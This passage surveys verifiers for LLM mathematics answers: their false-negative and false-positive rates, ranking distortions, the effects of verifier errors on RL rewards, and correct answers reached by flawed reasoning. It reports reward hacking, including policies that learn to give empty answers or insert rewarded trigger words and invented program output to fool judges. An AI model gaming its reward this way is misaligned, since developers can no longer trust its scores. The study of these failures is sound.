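Hand marking is slow, which limits how many forms of an answer a study can test. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids hand marking by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or replacing a fraction with an unreduced one. The rewritten answer is still correct, so any rejection is a false negative. Other rewrites change the meaning, so accepting one is a false positive. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them artificially generated, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

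The audit covered four configurations. The first two were Math-Verify with its default setting, which reads LaTeX, and with a restricted setting that reads only plain expressions such as 1/2. The third was a string normaliser derived from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that tries a string comparison, then a numerical one with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, then SymPy. Xin's main result is the share of equivalent answers that each configuration accepted, counting only the kinds of rewrite it supports. The table's middle column also includes the unsupported kinds, using Xin's counts.

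| Configuration | Supported rewrites | All 31,266 equivalent pairs | Supported, without generated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain | 53.8% | 41.7% | 57.5% |

Xin describes the range from 53.8% to 95.2% as a spread on identical inputs, but the configurations were not all scored on the same pairs. The string normaliser ranks first only because Xin does not count against it the unreduced fractions and rewritten sets, all of which it rejects. On all the pairs together, it is level with the cascade. The cascade also moves slightly ahead when the generated answers are removed, although Xin writes that the order stays the same. The gap between these two and the plain setting of Math-Verify is large in every column.

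The two settings of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of pairs. Close to half of those disagreements involve forms that the plain setting does not support, so the figure partly reflects using the wrong setting for the data. Still, the name of a library is not enough to identify a verifier. Even verdicts on rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 3/8 and 0.375, depended on the configuration. The string normaliser rejected 25.4% of them, and the plain setting rejected 19.1%.

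Xin also concludes that the main problem is untidy text rather than difficult mathematics, because whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0% of the default setting's failures. Adding a full stop after ½ was enough to change the result. The default setting rejected 37.2% of whitespace and punctuation rewrites, compared with about 2.8% of the other pairs. However, their share of failures also depends on how many of them the test contains, and they make up 15,704 of its 31,266 pairs. If they were a tenth of the pairs, they would cause about 60% of failures, and the setting would accept about 94% of answers instead of 79.9%.

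Real responses may contain fewer still. For example, an extractor that reads only the contents of a box never passes on a full stop after it. Xin acknowledges that models don't produce the rewrites at equal rates and does not estimate the effect on any model's score. The audit is therefore better evidence of which forms cause a verifier to make mistakes than of how often it makes them.

### Large numbers and missing verdicts

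The audit's clearest false positive comes from the cascade's numerical tolerance, which is 1 part in 10,000 of the reference answer. If the reference is 10,000, the cascade accepts 10,001. The allowed difference grows with the reference, so the cascade rejects 5,001 when the reference is 5,000 but accepts anything within 100 of 1,000,000.

Xin tested 1,287 answers that were off by one. The cascade rejected all 1,081 whose reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose reference answer was 10,000 or more. The other three configurations rejected all 1,287. The cascade's overall false positive rate on this test, 16.0%, therefore depends only on the share of large reference answers in the test. The flaw would not appear on a benchmark drawn from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where answers run from 0 to 999. It matters more for counting problems with large answers,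 where being off by one is a common mistake.

A smaller tolerance can prevent false matches but reject correctly rounded answers. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, the documentation of another open-source verifier, gives a default relative tolerance of one in a billion. A numerical test with that tolerance rejects 10,001 as a match for 10,000, but it also rejects 0.333333 as a match for 1/3. Comparing whole numbers exactly and keeping the looser tolerance for decimals would avoid both errors.

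The cascade's false negatives all came from parsing failures. It returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the equivalent answers, and it accepted every one of those. On the rest, including all 2,062 unreduced fractions and all 634 rewritten sets, it could not parse the expression and stopped with an error. The string normaliser always returned a verdict, and its errors were rejections.

An evaluator can act on an error message, for example by passing the answer to a different verifier, but a mistaken rejection looks the same as a justified one. That advantage disappears if the software records every error as a wrong answer. Errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. If it crashes on every wrong answer of a certain kind, it accepts none of them, so a careless count gives it a false positive rate of zero on those answers. Xin therefore recommends reporting the share of answers that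 receive a verdict alongside the error rates.

Some programs distinguish answers they cannot judge from wrong ones. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier* returns an error status when it cannot read one of the answers. *AutoVerifier* (2026) uses rules to decide only clear cases and leaves ambiguous ones to a fallback verifier. Manual analysis of 80 cases where the combined system disagreed with the recorded labels attributed 53 to faulty labels or real ambiguity and 27 to the verifier.

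### Error rates on models' own answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on answers generated by language models. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and had several models answer them. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether each answer agreed with the reference. Its labels closely matched those of two human annotators, with a kappa of 0.93 on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each verifier's recall on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason at length.

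| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Precision was about 0.99 or higher throughout, so an answer that passed was almost certainly correct. With a weaker model, the same error rates would give lower precision. The paper's headline recall of 86% is for the VERL verifier, which mainly compares strings. The other two interpret LaTeX and rejected about half as many correct answers. Among the mathematics collections, all three did worst on Skywork-OR1, which Huang and colleagues describe as challenging. Recall was much lower outside mathematics, between 0.35 and 0.58 on a collection of general science questions.

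Recall was lower for stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on answers from the two long-reasoning models in the study, well below its recall on answers from the weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models solve and whose answers the rules tend to misjudge. If so, the decline comes from the problems as much as from how the models write. Gupta and Joshi report that verification failures cluster by problem, with a correlation of 0.53 among eight responses to the same one, so a verifier that rejects one correct answer to a problem is more likely to reject the others.

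Xu and colleagues looked only at rejected answers. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection, and a rule-based program called Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models rechecked these, and the 87,000 responses (38.5%) that both approved were counted as correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

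The paper's abstract describes this as over 38% of model-generated responses, which makes the verifier sound far worse than it was. The verifier correctly accepted most of the roughly one million responses. It wrongly rejected 87,000, or roughly a tenth of all correct answers, which is about the same rate as in Huang and colleagues' study. When a model is usually right, it produces few wrong answers to reject, so false negatives make up a large share of the rejections.

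The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as writing an interval instead of an inequality. The share of mistaken rejections also varied by problem source and exceeded half for a set of Chinese school problems.

Recall can be far lower when answers take more varied forms. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn olympiad skills from textbooks, checks answers with rules first, then uses a language model to recheck those the rules reject. Of 2,492 accepted answers, the rules accepted only 739, or 29.65%. The language model accepted the rest, including intervals written as inequalities and short verbal answers. This recall figure is accurate only if the language model's verdicts are correct, and it comes from one model's answers to 280 questions.

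He and colleagues tried five verifiers before choosing one for training their Skywork-OR1 models. They dropped the Qwen2.5 verifier because it lost exponents and Prime Verifier because it sometimes stalled. Of the remaining three, the original MATH verifier and DeepScaleR's wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected more answers than Math-Verify. The team published no error rates. Their rejection of the Qwen2.5 verifier seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that the Qwen-Math verifier performs about as well as Math-Verify, possibly because the two teams tested different versions.

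He and colleagues added their own steps to Math-Verify. Their program uses Math-Verify to parse the answer that follows the reasoning and accepts it immediately if the resulting string is identical to the reference. Otherwise, it puts the reference inside a LaTeX box and runs Math-Verify's full comparison. They call the box crucial because parsing the bare reference could change the expression.

### How false negatives change rankings

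A verifier can rank two models in the wrong order if its recall is higher on one model's answers than on the other's. Suppose model A solves 78% of a benchmark, model B solves 80%, and the verifier accepts no wrong answers. If the verifier accepts 97% of model A's correct answers, which are simple, but only 92% of model B's, which are more elaborate expressions, model A scores about 75.7% and model B scores 73.6%.

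| Model | True accuracy | Recall | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 0.97 | 75.7% |
| B | 80% | 0.92 | 73.6% |

Model B's 2-point lead becomes a deficit of about 2 points. The verifier would need a recall of at least 0.946 on model B's answers to rank the two models correctly. To correct the scores, an evaluator has to know the verifier's recall on each model's answers, which they can estimate by marking a sample of each model's rejected answers by hand.

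Switching verifiers has changed model rankings. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, included 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems and required models to end with a set sentence: "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The original verifier often failed to recognize correct answers in any other form, including boxed ones. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 submitted models with a new verifier. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers, almost tripled their scores, and the top 20 in mathematics changed substantially.

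Hugging Face's examples are more persuasive evidence for its new verifier than the higher scores. For example, the old program found no answer in a boxed 5, and it rejected the response k = 1 when the reference answer was 1. Higher scores alone would not prove that the new verifier was better, since a program that accepted every answer would raise them even more, and Hugging Face was assessing its own product.

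Changes in format can also distort the measured effect of training. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* includes results for Qwen3-8B before and after CRISP, a training method that shortens its responses. Under scorer A, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rises from 18.55% to 84.97%, and under scorer B it rises from 78.15% to 85.70%. Under scorer C, it falls from 96.35% to 93.00%.

After training, the model wrote plainer expressions and often ended with the requested "Answer:" line and no box. This raised its score under scorer A, but Math-Verify's default extraction missed some of the unboxed answers, such as words and single letters. A second pass that read the "Answer:" line added 3.23 points to the trained model's score, bringing it to 96.23%, and at most 0.73 points to the original model's. With the second pass, the two models score less than a point apart, so nearly all of the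 66-point gain under scorer A came from the change of format.

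## Checking the final answer with a language model

A model-based verifier uses a language model instead of hand-written comparison rules. The model receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and decides only whether the response's final answer agrees with the reference. It doesn't have to solve the problem. To match 45° with π/4, for example, it only needs to convert units, which is much easier than finding the angle. Even a verifier that compares answers perfectly will repeat any mistake in the reference answer.

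Whether a response agrees with the reference answer can depend on the question. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem about the partial pressures of ethanol and 1-propanol in a solution. The reference is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr", and the response gives 30.0 torr for ethanol and 26.32 torr for 1-propanol. Only the question shows which number in the reference belongs to which substance. A rule-based verifier rejected this response, and a model-based one accepted it.

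### Prompted models, trained verifiers and hybrids

The simplest model-based verifier is a general-purpose model prompted to give a verdict. It needs no extra training, but its reply may be unusable if the program reading it can only process a single word and the model starts writing out its reasoning.

Other developers fine-tune a small model on labelled examples. Ma and colleagues trained General-Verifier, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on verdicts from Google's much larger Gemini 2.0. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by asking a small DeepSeek model for several verdicts on each answer, keeping those that matched GPT-4o's, and training the small model on about 20,000 of them. Both verifiers are generative, so they write out reasoning before the verdict, while the xVerify models are discriminative and output only the verdict.

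A hybrid checker applies rules first and runs a language model only on the answers the rules reject. It accepts an answer if either the rules or the model accepts it, so the model can recover correct answers the rules missed, but it can't remove the rules' false positives and adds some of its own. Hybrids also require less computation than running a model on every answer, because the rules accept most of the correct ones.

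### Accuracy on finished responses

Huang and colleagues tested model-based verifiers on answers to problems from the same four mathematics collections they had used to test rules, again with GPT-4o's labels as the standard. The table shows results averaged over the four collections, for each verifier alone and for a hybrid in which Math-Verify runs first.

| Verifier | Precision alone | Recall alone | Precision in hybrid | Recall in hybrid |
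|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 0.99 | 0.93 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (prompted) | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (prompted) | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| xVerify-3B (trained) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The prompted DeepSeek model rejected almost a quarter of correct answers when used alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that small models can overthink simple comparisons. In a hybrid, rules handle those comparisons, and adding the same model raises recall from 0.93 to 0.96.

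The precision figures are high partly because most of the answers were correct. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, random guessing had a precision of only 0.17. The DeepSeek model's precision was 0.68, so about a third of the answers it accepted were wrong, and General-Verifier's was 0.90.

Ma and colleagues report a much larger advantage over rules. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted, a rule-based verifier built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%, compared with 78.7% for General-Verifier. The answers came from many subjects, including ones where answers are often phrases or lists, so the 22.2% is weak evidence of how rules perform on mathematics alone. General-Verifier was also trained on Gemini's verdicts, which gives it an advantage when those verdicts are the standard. Because the sample contains only answers that Gemini accepted, the comparison cannot measure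 false positives.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, the study's rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, while its language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These results and those of Huang and colleagues suggest that model-based verifiers have no typical error rate.

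*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison. Its main set has 1,000 questions, over half of them mathematical, each with one response that people labelled correct and one they labelled wrong. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two over whether the response was correct. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

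| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 50.00% | 70.90% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (prompted) | 60.95% | 33.90% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (prompted) | 81.10% | 51.50% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 93.15% | 72.60% |
| Qwen3-32B (prompted) | 95.80% | 71.80% |
| gpt-oss-120b (prompted) | 95.85% | 87.90% |
| CompassVerifier-32B (trained) | 92.55% | 87.90% |

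On the main set, the best prompted models reached about 96%. Math-Verify scored 85.60% on numerical answers and did poorly mainly on multiple-choice and verbal ones. GPT-4o's weak points included answers with several values (87%) and equations (78%). Yan and colleagues found that models often reject a correct list because its order differs from the reference, or a correct expression because it is not simplified.

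In the hard set, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a program that rejects everything would score 70.9%, and GPT-4o barely beat that. Yan and colleagues selected the cases using five models, including Qwen3-32B but not gpt-oss-120b. At most three of the five could be right on any case, which limited their average accuracy to about 60%. The selection therefore explains part of the gap between Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. The large share of wrong responses among these disputed cases fits Yan and colleagues' observation that larger models tend to err by accepting wrong answers.

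An unrelated benchmark, also named *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), uses harder questions, about 4,000 university-level and competition problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. One model, QwQ-32B, wrote all the responses, and people labelled them. Mathematics was the hardest subject for the trained verifiers. The published recall figures are consistent with 362 of the roughly 1,000 mathematics answers being correct, which is enough to calculate how many wrong answers each verifier accepted.

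| Verifier | Accuracy in mathematics | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B (trained) | 81.6% | 56% | about 4% |
| Qwen3-14B (prompted) | 85.4% | 80% | about 12% |
| General-Verifier (trained) | 68.8% | 88% | about 42% |

Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are strict and general-purpose models are lenient. xVerify fits this pattern, but General-Verifier, also a trained verifier, was the most lenient of these three. General-Verifier probably did poorly partly because Ma and colleagues had trained it on short extracted answers, while Li and colleagues gave it whole responses, averaging over 4,500 tokens (words or word fragments), and a prompt written for xVerify. A verifier's error rates can depend heavily on its prompt and on how much of the response it reads.

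Some of the recall figures are also hard to explain. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on a verdict's length from 8 tokens to about 4,000, Qwen2.5-7B's recall in mathematics fell from 92% to 48% while its accuracy stayed at 78%. A higher limit should hardly affect a model that normally replies with only a verdict.

The strongest models in these tests date from 2025. Today's leading models are much better at mathematics and probably make fewer mistakes when comparing answers. They are less practical for training, because the verifier has to mark every response the policy writes. Huang and colleagues mostly tested models with up to 7 billion parameters for this reason, and Yan and colleagues note that verification can take about as much compute as writing the responses.

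### The same verifiers as training rewards

Huang and colleagues then used several of these verifiers as rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B with Group Relative Policy Optimization on the DeepScaleR problems. They used a different verifier in each run and tested each run's best checkpoint (saved version of the model) on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Verifier used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
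| No training | 41.0% |
| Math-Verify | 55.0% |
| Hybrid with prompted DeepSeek model | 57.3% |
| Hybrid with General-Verifier | 57.0% |
| Hybrid with R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6% |

The hybrid with the prompted DeepSeek model beat the rules by 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time. The gain was 5.1 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has only 30 problems, and 0.3 points on OlympiadBench.

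R1-Distill-Verifier, a fine-tuned version of the same DeepSeek model, was more accurate on finished responses, both alone and in a hybrid, but it was a worse reward. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply, while the reward it would have received from GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had learned to write responses that contain no answer, which some judges accept. The 55.6% comes from the best checkpoint, so it understates the damage. In another run, on the Skywork-OR1 problems, the hybrid with this verifier reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules.

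The prompted DeepSeek model was not hacked in training, but it accepted many of the deliberately deceptive responses that Huang and colleagues later tested it with. They suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the flaw. A run without hacking therefore shows only that one policy did not find an exploit in the time it had. The discriminative xVerify-3B rejected nearly all the deceptive responses, and in a training run its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative verifiers for training, though they tested only one in a training run.

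Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad verifiers. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with verifiers of different quality and found that those with higher VerifyBench scores generally produced larger gains. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the experiment, verifiers with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, and those with 92% or more improved it. Differences between good verifiers seem to matter much less. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an xVerify model that was far more accurate than Math-Verify improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

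### How random errors weaken training

If a verifier's errors are random, depending only on whether the answer is correct, one number describes their effect on the learning signal:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

The false negative rate is 1 minus the recall. If acceptance gives a reward of 1 and rejection gives 0, the average reward is 1 minus the false negative rate for a correct response and the false positive rate for a wrong one. J is the difference between these averages, which is the extra reward a policy can expect for a correct response.

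Group Relative Policy Optimization compares each response's reward with the group's average. If a perfect verifier marks eight responses and two are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct response is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. When the verifier is the language model that Cai and colleagues tested, correct responses receive 0.838 on average and wrong ones 0.336. The group average is then (2 × 0.838 + 6 × 0.336)/8 ≈ 0.462, so correct responses are on average 0.38 above it and wrong ones 0.13 below.

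| Verifier | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Cai and colleagues' rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | +0.67 | −0.22 |
| Cai and colleagues' language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | +0.38 | −0.13 |

Both values in each row are J times those of the perfect verifier. The false positive rate raises every response's expected reward equally, and subtracting the average removes that increase. Dividing by the standard deviation then changes the scale again but not the direction.

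Rad, Filom and colleagues analysed this relationship in *Rate or Fate?* (2026). Their theory predicts that a policy learns more slowly as J falls towards 0, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative, because wrong responses then receive more reward than correct ones. They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and flipping some of the rewards at random, with five runs for each setting. Gupta and Joshi report that the results broadly agreed with the theory. They also describe a mathematics experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, giving a J of 0.2. The policy still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors.

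It is less certain whether random errors only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with random verifier errors. More compute should make up for errors that only slow learning, but the accuracy gap remained even when the researchers greatly increased the number of responses per problem. In the MATH-500 experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped 30% of rewards, although J was still 0.4.

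J also weights the two kinds of error equally, though their effects may differ. At a J of 0.3, Rad and colleagues' models solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a small difference in the same direction on another programming task. The peak reward was 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. Each of these rewards comes from one random seed, and the paper warns against inferring a general preference for precision or recall from such pairs.

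A developer who knows both error rates can undo the shrinkage on average by replacing each reward r with (r − false positive rate)/J. With Cai and colleagues' language model, an accepted response then gets 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. Correct responses average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, individual rewards become noisier as J falls, and the developer must apply the correction after the algorithm has scaled the rewards, or the scaling will cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) tests a correction of this type, with error rates estimated from a small labelled set. Its correction requires J to be above 0 and, in practice, uses the same pair of rates throughout, which is a poor assumption if the policy can change them.

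### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A policy can change a verifier's error rates when the errors are systematic, for example when they depend on a response's wording. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors on adding and subtracting decimals (e.g. 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756), a task simple enough to mark perfectly. They added one kind of error at a time to an exact verifier and trained two models for up to 500 steps. The table shows the share of new problems each model then solved in one attempt. Before training, the models solved 20.6% and 16.2%.

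| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
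| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives delay learning without much effect on final performance. This fits most of the results, but OLMo3 was still 13.5 points behind after training with 50% random false negatives. Systematic false negatives did little harm because the models learned to avoid the rejected format.

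Systematic false positives had much worse effects. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, both models soon learned to give answers within 10% of the correct value. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Every response to a problem then earned the same reward, so no response scored above or below the group average and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models began their responses with the word and continued with mostly correct arithmetic.

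Rewarding "python" caused a collapse. The models learned to write something that looked like a Python program, followed by an invented output, rather than just inserting the word into otherwise normal solutions. They had no way to run the program, so the number was usually wrong, but the verifier accepted it.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared the exact verifier's scores for responses containing a trigger with its scores for other responses to the same problem. They call the average difference, scaled as in training, the trigger's conditional advantage. They then trained OLMo3 in 51 runs, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and phrases with a positive one tended to cause a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually did no harm, because the policy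 stopped using them before they became common. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the original model's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. When the verifier rewarded it, the model began to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy ended at about 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses, and that run ended at 89% accuracy.

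In two tests, J at the start of training did not predict how well the policy learned. In the first, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which made J almost 0. The policy still learned the arithmetic, because Qwen3 switched to Chinese and OLMo3 learned to confuse the language detector. In the second, the verifier accepted approximate answers only on one side of the correct value, either too high or too low. It accepted half the range of wrong answers that a two-sided verifier did, so its initial J was higher. Training still went worse, probably because the reward pushed the policy towards consistent over- or underestimates.

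The effect of a flaw also depends on the policy and on how consistently the flaw produces false acceptances. A Qwen2.5 model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw did not affect it. The base models did not exploit the flaw when "python" earned a false acceptance only half the time.

These were artificial flaws in a simple task, and a real judge may have several that interact. But Huang and colleagues' hacked verifier failed in the same way. It made few errors on ordinary responses until the policy found responses that it would wrongly accept. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* supports the same conclusion, according to Gupta and Joshi. Its training runs tolerated many random errors, but the best reward was only 0.704 with a real 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

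Occasional use of a better verifier can limit the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed when the exact verifier was used on one step in ten, but preventing collapse required using it on one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi recommend that developers measure a verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training.

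## Correct answers reached without a valid derivation

Even a verifier that never misjudged a final answer would not examine the working behind it. Researchers who treat a high score as evidence of good reasoning rely on an inference:

- **Premise 1:** The final answer matches the reference answer.
- **Premise 2:** A response is unlikely to reach a matching answer unless its reasoning is sound.
- **Conclusion:** The reasoning is probably sound.

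Final-answer scores are weakest as evidence of sound reasoning on the hardest problems, even if sound reasoning always gives the right answer and flawed reasoning rarely does. Suppose flawed reasoning gives the right answer 5% of the time. A model that reasons soundly on 80% of a benchmark's problems gets another 1% right by luck, so about 99% of its correct answers come from sound reasoning. On a harder benchmark where it reasons soundly on only 5% of problems, it gets another 4.75% right by luck, and the share drops to about 51%.

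### How flawed reasoning reaches a correct answer

Guessing is the simplest way to reach a correct answer without a valid derivation. On the AIME, where answers run from 0 to 999, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But evaluators often let a model make many attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts has the correct answer. With 1,024 attempts per problem, random guessing would get about 64% of problems right (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴). *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, the share of problems on which at least a chosen proportion of attempts is correct. Random guessing would rarely meet that threshold, even if it were set low.

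An error can also leave the requested answer unchanged. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* where the solver needs only the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculates the sum as 3.31758 instead of 3.847 but still gives the correct answer, 3.

Special cases often suggest the right answer without proving it. One training problem in IneqMath, a collection of olympiad-level inequalities, is to find the largest C for which

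√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C

for all real a, b and c. Setting all three to 1/2 makes the left side 3√2/2, which is the correct answer. This calculation shows that C cannot be larger, but not that the left side never falls below 3√2/2 for other values.

A model may also remember the answer. Wang and colleagues show a response by Llama-3.1-70B to an AIME problem. The response lists seven steps, such as deriving a formula and simplifying it, but carries out none of them and still gives the correct answer, 245. The problem seems to come from the 2022 exam, so the model may well have seen the answer in training.

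*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classifies the flaws in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's solutions that reached the correct answer. It calls an unexplained jump to a correct result a "miracle step".

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Dividing by x without checking that x is not 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
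| Generalising from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the correct x = 1003 after confused working | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when only the absolute value matters | 15 |

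Many teachers would deduct little for an unchecked condition, the most common of these flaws, but a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported.

To investigate miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most probable answers to each problem. Depending on the benchmark, these included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems. Sixty-four different random guesses would include the correct answer to an AIME problem only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Mang and colleagues consider memorisation a likely contributor but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A model can also use the details of a problem to narrow down the plausible answers.

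### How common flawed solutions are

Wang and colleagues had people check solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models that reached the correct answer, ignoring minor errors that did not affect it. The share of flawed solutions was higher on harder benchmarks. Letting the model make more attempts and choosing the one that a reward model scored highest raised accuracy but did not close the gap between automatic and human marks. The gap was wider for pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt ends in the right answer.

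The lowest rates of valid derivations behind correct answers come from proof-based competitions. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis by Mahdavi and colleagues of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When a model's final answer was correct, the whole solution was correct 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and never for three other models.

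*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger comparison between models. Its benchmark, IneqMath, turns inequality proofs into problems with a checkable answer, either the best constant or the correct relation between two expressions. One language model checks the final answer, and four others check the reasoning for conclusions drawn from special cases, logical gaps, improper approximations and miscalculations. A solution must pass all five checks. The table adds later results from the IneqMath leaderboard, and its last column is the third divided by the second.

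| Model | Correct answer | Passes all five checks | Share of correct answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
| Grok 4 | 76.0% | 8.0% | 11% |
| o3-pro | 68.5% | 46.0% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 71% |

Grok 4 has the highest answer accuracy in the table, but GPT-5 passes all the checks almost six times as often. The gap between answers and derivations varies too much between models, so no single correction would fit them all. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

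Guessing between a few options does not seem to explain the drop from answer accuracy to overall accuracy. Random choice gets 16.7% of the relation problems right, but the average drop in Sheng and colleagues' results was larger for constants (42.9 points) than for relations (33.5 points). The most common flaw was a logical gap, which the judge found in 85.0% of solutions on average.

Some of these gaps may be only in the write-up, because OpenAI does not release o1's full reasoning and the hidden text may have included the missing steps. The judges also make mistakes. On solutions that people had marked, three of the four step judges agreed with the human verdict at least 91% of the time, but the one that checks calculations agreed only 71% of the time. Because a single objection fails a solution, four judges that each wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions could together reject up to 20%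 of them.

### Solution hacking

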